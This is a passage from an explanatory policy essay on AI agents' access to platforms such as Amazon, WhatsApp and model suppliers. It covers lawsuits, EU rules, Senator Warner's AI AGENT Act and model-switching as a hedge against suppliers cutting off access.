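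In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues tested a filter on X without asking the company. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts hostile to the other party. Moving those posts down the feed for about a week made people feel roughly two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made them feel colder by a similar amount. Independent filters can therefore affect users' political attitudes, but this one worked only in a desktop browser, and most people use social media through phone apps, which don't allow such changes.

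Middleware that relies on a platform's permission can lose that permission. Block Party was a service that filtered harassment on Twitter. Its software worked and its users wanted it, but Twitter controlled its access to the platform. Block Party suspended its Twitter product in 2023 after Twitter sharply raised the price of that access.

### The fight over access

Shopping agents have run into the same problem. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and getting around a technical block. It argued that outside services should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same permissions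 as the customer.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon for the time being and ordered Perplexity to stop. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's agent entered Amazon accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and an appeals court temporarily put the order on hold that month.

The case depends on whose permission counts. In 2016 the same appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a site that gathered people's social networks in one place. The court held that Power Ventures broke federal computer-crime law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had agreed. Kapoor and colleagues' example of an agent that combines several social feeds is close to what Power Ventures did, so under this reasoning a platform could shut out such an agent by sending a letter telling it to stop.

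Amazon has reason to be cautious, since a hijacked agent could empty a customer's account. It also earned more than $50 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay for better placement in search results, and an agent that ignores those ads threatens that income. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) cites a report that Amazon changed its code to keep rival agents out, although its chief executive had sounded open to them. Some small retailers have complained that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" agent listed their products without asking.

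Messaging apps have also restricted AI assistants. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to bar general-purpose AI assistants from January 15, 2026, which left Meta's own assistant as the main one in the app. Meta said that outside chatbots strained a system it had built for customer service. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and in February the European Commission told Meta it intended to order the same in the rest of the European Economic Area.

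A platform can grant competitors access and still price them out. In March, Meta offered to admit rival assistants in Europe for a year, for a reported fee of about 5 to 13 euro cents a message, depending on the country. At those prices, an assistant that sent 20 messages a day would cost its operator between €30 and €78 a month, more than most people pay for the assistant itself.

These measures concern companies that offer an assistant to the public. OpenClaw users typically link it to their personal WhatsApp account, as they would link a laptop. WhatsApp's terms restrict automated use, so these users risk WhatsApp closing their account.

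The European Union also regulates the largest platforms through the Digital Markets Act. It requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other messaging services that ask, and Google and Apple to give outside developers the same access to phone features as their own products get. In January 2026 the Commission opened six-month proceedings to specify how this applies to AI on Android, where Google's Gemini can use features that rival assistants can't. It also began to specify which search data Google must share with competitors and whether AI chatbot providers qualify. Sharing that data could eventually ease the shortage of independent search indexes.

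The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the first designations, in 2023, included none. Its access rules benefit companies that make assistants, without giving people a general right to send their own agent into a shop.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants to create that right in the United States. He released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21, although Genasci Smith and colleagues still called it a discussion draft in August. Warner is the only sponsor of the bill, S. 5051, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending there.

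The bill's chances look poor. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and Warner will have to reintroduce it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) connects it to an earlier attempt, his ACCESS Act, which he first introduced in 2019 and which has never become law.

The bill uses the term "custodial user agent" for software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform. The June text, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Their users could appoint one or more agents to handle purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The platforms would have several obligations:

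- They would run an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and publish instructions for connecting to it.
- They would give competing agents a connection equivalent to the one their own agent uses.
- They could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. An agent's provider could ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to review the fee.
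- They could refuse an agent on security grounds, but would have to explain why, report the refusal to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days). The FTC could overturn the refusal.

Meta would have trouble charging 13 cents a message in the United States under these rules unless it could show comparable costs.

The agent would also have duties. It could not act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause the user foreseeable harm, or violate the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It could use the user's data only for the job and never for advertising or profiling. Users couldn't waive these duties, which makes the data rule stricter than the one in Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal, where informed consent is enough.

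In the phone-plan example, an operator that took the $50 and steered its customer to plan B would almost certainly break the rules. The wording is awkward because software can't receive a commission, so the FTC would have to treat the operator's gain as the agent's. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the duties as a ban on self-dealing that effectively binds providers. But if the operator gives the commission some weight and the agent still picks plan A, the customer has lost nothing and the ban wouldn't apply. Under the stricter standards for browsers and fiduciaries, this is already a breach.

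The penalties could be large because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. A company that steered 100,000 people and earned $5 million in commissions would owe $10 million even at $100 a person. Steering would be harder to detect than to punish. Agents would have to keep records of their actions and show them to the user on request, but those records would list the purchase of plan B and might not mention plan A.

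Even if the bill passed, it wouldn't settle when an agent's purchase legally binds its user, or who pays if a request to "book a good hotel in New York" leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. It also wouldn't cover an agent that operates the user's own browser, as Comet does, because it is designed for agents that use a separate entrance. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon would therefore continue unless Perplexity changed its product to use that entrance. Kapoor and colleagues want a ban on blocking agents from ordinary screens, and that ban would cover Comet.

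Platforms can fairly object that requiring them to let agents in gives attackers one more way in. Much also depends on standards for proving that a user appointed an agent. The bill would give a federal standards agency 180 days to identify or write them. In Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, law professor Ellen Goodman points out that the bill's prerequisites are not yet in place.

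### Would people who run their own agent have to register?

The June draft would require every "provider" to register with the FTC before its agent uses a platform's official interface, and it defines the term to include people who run an agent only for themselves. A retired teacher running OpenClaw on an old laptop would have to register, as Google would.

The burden depends mostly on whether the FTC lets providers register by vouching for themselves, which the draft allows but doesn't require. If it did, registering could take a few minutes online. Otherwise the FTC, or a certification body it recognizes, would have up to 180 days to evaluate each registration, and the draft doesn't specify whether the agent could use the interface in the meantime. If 100,000 people registered and each evaluation took only ten minutes, the work would occupy about eight people for a year.

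Registered users would also take on duties that make little sense for them. They would have to take reasonable measures to stop the agent from harming its user, even though they are that user, keep records for themselves, and meet each platform's security standards. An individual who failed those standards would probably give up, whereas a company could hire a lawyer to appeal.

The draft's clause on delegation could cause more trouble. It bars an agent from handing its authority to an AI system that another company operates unless the user expressly agrees and that system has the same duties. Many self-hosted agents call a hosted model. If asking GPT-6 Astra what to buy counts as handing over authority, OpenAI would owe a duty of loyalty to people who only rent its model. OpenAI could argue that its model merely proposes actions, which the user's software carries out. The draft doesn't resolve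 this, so it is unclear whether the law would apply to the model maker at all.

People could still run an unregistered agent, since registration is required only to use the official interface. But a platform could refuse to admit the agent, and the law would no longer help them object.

British banking has a right of access that works well for companies but less well for individuals who want to connect their own software. Since 2018 the largest banks have had to connect to outside apps that their customers choose, and by mid-2025 the system had about 15 million user connections. The apps' makers need authorization from the financial regulator, so hobbyists usually have to go through a licensed company to reach their own accounts. The AI AGENT Act could avoid this by exempting people who act only for themselves. The platform would check that the account holder appointed the agent and hold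 that person responsible, as it already does when someone logs in with a password.

### When the model supplier is also a competitor

Even if every shop has to admit an agent, the agent still needs a model, and the company that supplies the model can have its own reasons to cut off access. Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI agents, relied on models from several companies. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, then bought Cursor. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI models, and proposed November 12 as the cutoff date.

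That gave Cursor 76 days. Windsurf, a similar program, got less than five days' notice in June 2025, when Anthropic cut most of its access amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored the access. In both cases the supplier reacted to an actual or expected change of owner, which the program's users had no say in.

OpenAI and Anthropic can reasonably decline to strengthen a rival, and US antitrust law rarely forces a company to supply its competitors. But this directly affects the small companies that Kapoor and colleagues hope will build agent advocates, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their own agents. A small company that succeeds with one of their hosted models becomes its supplier's competitor.

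Suppliers have also put limits on people who host their own agents. Google restricted some subscribers who ran its models through OpenClaw, and in April 2026 Anthropic barred OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions. Both companies had a plausible reason, since an agent that works all day can use far more computing than a flat fee pays for. But a supplier that includes its own agent in the subscription and charges outside agents by the token gives customers a reason to choose its agent, even if an outside one would serve them better.

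The AI AGENT Act might help separate agents from model makers. The June draft includes AI services among the platforms it covers, and ChatGPT almost certainly has more than 50 million American users. A subscriber could argue that their own agent has the same right to use ChatGPT that they do. OpenAI could still set usage limits that reflect its costs. The bill would probably do nothing for Cursor, which buys access as a business.

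Software that switches between models is a cheaper protection. Vendors expect requests in slightly different formats, and this software translates the agent's requests so that the user can change vendors by editing one setting. OpenClaw does this itself, and services such as OpenRouter do it for many programs. If one vendor raises its price, goes offline or bars the user, the agent can continue with another within minutes.

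Switching is harder than that suggests. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so a skill that works with one may fail with another. Anything the old vendor stored on its own servers stays there. The replacement may also be weaker, especially if the user has to fall back on a local model.

A switching service is also one more company that sees every request, and it needs permission from the same suppliers to resell their models. It can't protect users if the leading suppliers all adopt the same restriction, which is quite possible when they all sell agents. It also doesn't reveal whether a model favors somebody.

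A supplier can't withdraw a downloaded model, so it makes sense to test one on ordinary errands now and then, before a supplier cuts off the model the agent usually uses.
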